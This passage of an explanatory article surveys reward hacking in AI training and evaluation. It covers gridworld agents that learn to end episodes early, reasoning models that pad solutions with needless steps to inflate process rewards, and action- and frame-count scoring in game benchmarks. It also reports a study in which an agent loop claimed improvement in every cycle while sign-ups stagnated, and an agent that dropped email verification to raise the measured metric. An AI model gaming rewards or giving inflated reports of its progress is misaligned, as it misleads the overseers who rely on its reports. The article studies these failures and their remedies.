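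A second gridworld, Island Navigation, showed the same problem with a step penalty. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each action subtracts 1, and falling into the water ends the episode. The three smaller models learned to head for the water, because dying quickly loses fewer points than wandering until the episode reaches its cap. This was a local optimum, since reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. The untrained models already averaged between −2 and −8 points, which suggests that they were ending most episodes within a few actions and that training reinforced this behavior. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal.

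### Rewarding each step of written reasoning

Training a model to solve mathematics problems can produce the same fault. The steps of a written solution correspond to actions, and the correct answer corresponds to the flag. Since a reward for the answer alone is sparse, some designers add a process reward model, a second network that scores each step. If the scores are positive and the designer adds them up, each extra step raises the total, as each extra action does under a survival reward.

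Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. They proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip caps each step's score at a threshold and then subtracts the threshold, so a step at or above it earns 0 and a weaker step earns a negative amount. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, and drops the score of the last step.

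In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) transform the scores so that the total from any step onwards equals the lowest original score among those steps. If a solution has four steps that score 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the total from the first step is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if the model inserts ten needless steps scoring 0.9 each before the last one.

| Method | Four steps | With ten needless steps |
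|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Delta works for the same reason as net movement. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the scores of a solution with n steps. The rewards add up to

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₙ₋₂ − sₙ₋₁) + sₙ₋₁ = s₁

The middle scores cancel, as the middle positions did in the corridor, so the number of steps no longer affects the total. Delta's total is the score of the first step, whereas net movement's was the final position minus the starting one. If the sum starts at a later step, the total is that step's score, so each step gets credit for its own quality and none for the steps that follow.

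A needless step with a high score still gets that credit. Delta therefore removes the reward for adding many such steps without penalizing any of them. Gao and colleagues say that their remedies can alleviate the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the remedies "prevent" models from gaming the reward through repetition or excessive length.

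A model can also exploit the sum without repeating itself. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, summing the scores made steps of general thinking more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, until the model wrote only thinking and never solved the problem. Taking the lowest score instead made every step in that example less likely, and the first incorrect step dropped the most. It also keeps the total within the range of a single score, however long the solution is, which the researchers say makes training more stable.

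All of these rules still need a reward for the correct answer. Under Clip, Delta and the lowest-score rule, two thinking steps that each score 0.9 receive a higher reward than the four-step solution above, even though they don't solve the problem. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh that advantage, just as the finish bonus had to outweigh the reward for waiting in the corridor.

A penalty on length can cause the opposite distortion. *ExpRL* (2026) divided solutions into steps at the headings that its model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, normally writes. After training with step rewards and a length penalty, many solutions had one heading or none. The number of headings stayed much more varied in a run without the penalty, so the researchers mainly blame the combination of step rewards and the penalty. But that run also used a different version of the model, which weakens the comparison.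 Fewer headings don't necessarily mean less reasoning, since a model can write just as much under one heading.

All of these experiments trained a model on the reward that it exploited, so they are cases of reward hacking in the strict sense.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks give a finished model a lower score if it takes more actions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced one such benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its games are puzzles on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do, what it controls and how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private games for competitions.

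The score for a completed level depends on h, the number of actions in a baseline taken from people playing the game for the first time, and a, the number the model used. Down to the human number of actions,

level score = (h/a)²

If the fork level were part of the benchmark, with a human baseline of 20 actions, the scores would be as follows.

| Behaviour | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finish promptly | 20 | 100% |
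| Finish with twice the human actions | 40 | 25% |
| Go to the wall, turn back and finish | 46 | 19% |
| Finish on the last action | 200 | 1% |
| Stay at the wall | 200 | 0% |

Later levels count more toward a game's total score. Suppose three levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model that matches the human baseline on the first two and needs twice as many actions on the third scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/6, or 62.5%. If it never finishes the third level, it scores 50%.

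This rule avoids the main fault of a plain step penalty, which is that a model can score higher by dying early than by finishing late. An unfinished level earns nothing, no matter how early the attempt ends. As a training reward, the rule would be as sparse as a reward given only for winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* defends counting actions as a way to compare people and programs on one scale, and argues that using fewer actions also means needing less data and facing fewer hazards. But the count leaves out the computation between actions, so a model can test a thousand plans in its written reasoning without adding to its total, while every move it tries in the game counts. The total also doesn't distinguish pacing back and forth from useful experiments. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squared term penalizes exploration heavily, even though a player without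 instructions has to explore.

The score is also much more sensitive to extra actions near the human level than far from it. Going from 20 to 40 actions lowers the score by 75 percentage points, while going from 200 to 400 lowers it by less than one. Two low-scoring models can therefore differ greatly in how much they wander and still have almost the same score. A model that paced back and forth and a model that stopped one move short of winning can both score zero.

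Comparisons between models also require the same games and the same harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates results on a hidden set of games from results on a public set. Programs tested on the hidden set ran offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours. Commercial models tested on the public set had no such limits, and nobody verified their scores in a standard way. A higher score on the public set therefore doesn't show that a model wasted fewer actions than one tested on the hidden set.

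### Counting frames in SpeedrunBench

*SPEEDRUNBENCH*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, measures how many frames a model needs to reach a goal in ten games. A frame is one screen update, about a sixtieth of a second. Counting frames separates models that would tie if the benchmark only tested completion. In Pokémon Blue, three models reached the first badge by choosing actions from screenshots.

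| Player | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |

The record is a harder standard than ARC-AGI-3's baseline, because record holders have practised the route and ARC-AGI-3's players were new to the game. The total frame count also doesn't show what the frames were used for. In the Claude Opus 5 run, much of the lost time came from two blackouts, in which the player's whole team is defeated. These were serious mistakes but not meaningless actions.

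In a second kind of test, the model receives no images of the screen. It writes a complete list of button presses, the program replays the list and reports when the player reached the goal, and the model revises the list over 200 turns. The weights stay fixed, but the model can use the score to improve, so the setup falls between training and a simple test. Only runs that reach the goal get a frame count, so the model can't improve its score just by surviving or covering distance.

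A language model can still get stuck on a slow route. On a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, 11 models started from a working run of 9,498 frames, and the best result was 8,412 frames. When the models had to find their own route, eight finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames and three never finished. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that a model with a working run makes local improvements to it but keeps its slow route. This resembles the local optimum in the fork level, where an agent that has practised one route does worse at first when it tries another. When the researchers allowed many replays per turn, some models improved much further, and GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on the first level of Super Mario Land.

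A fast run may also reflect what the model has read about the game. Starting from an existing run, the best model reduced the number of frames by 24.4% in Pokémon but only by 5.9% in Tuxemon, a similar but less widely known open-source game. Four of the 11 models never reached the first gym in Tuxemon. The games differ in other ways, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference. But the models also ranked differently in the two games, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

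### Agent loops that report progress

A game usually has a position or score that the model can't change by describing it, but in office work or programming, the model's own report may be the only measure of progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested what happens when a language model works in repeated cycles and someone has to decide after each one whether to keep its changes.

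The model edited a small website to increase sign-ups. A simulator on a separate network that the model couldn't reach calculated the sign-ups from four features of the site, including page size and the number of steps in the form. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, they accepted the model's own claim. In the second, they asked a stronger model, which read the files and the changes but didn't see the sign-ups. In the third, they kept a change only if sign-ups rose. They ran each method three times for six cycles, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

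| Basis for keeping a change | Changes kept, of 6 | Kept changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's judgement | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The model reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of cycles. In one run that relied on these reports, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. Three plausible additions, including a customer quotation, then lowered them to 91. The stronger model kept fewer bad changes but also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

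The 0% in the last row follows from the rule, which rejected every change that didn't help. The final sign-ups are better evidence, though three runs are too few to show how large the effect is. Park and Choi also repeated the third arrangement, telling the model whether each change was kept but not the sign-up numbers. The final average was 110, close to the original 113, so most of the benefit seems to come from discarding bad changes rather than giving the model better information.

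In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps in the form. The stronger model made no such mistakes on this task, while half of the changes kept on the basis of the first model's own claims still didn't help. An outside measurement therefore matters most when the text the judge reads doesn't contain the evidence of success.

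Nobody trained the model on these decisions, so its unfounded claims are a habit, not reward hacking in the strict sense. They would become a proxy reward if a designer trained on them. The study began with a real case in which a proxy like this was used without training. Over six weeks, an automated loop running a website accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated because each had produced new analysis, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

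The outside measurement is itself a proxy. When the model removed the step that checks email addresses, the simulator counted more sign-ups and the third arrangement kept the change. The stronger model had objected that these sign-ups would be unverified. Park and Choi also warn that accepting only immediate gains rules out changes that make things worse before they make them better. In the fork level, a rule that compared horizontal positions after every action would reject the first step back from the wall. The comparisons would have to be at least 27 actions apart for the correct route to count as progress.
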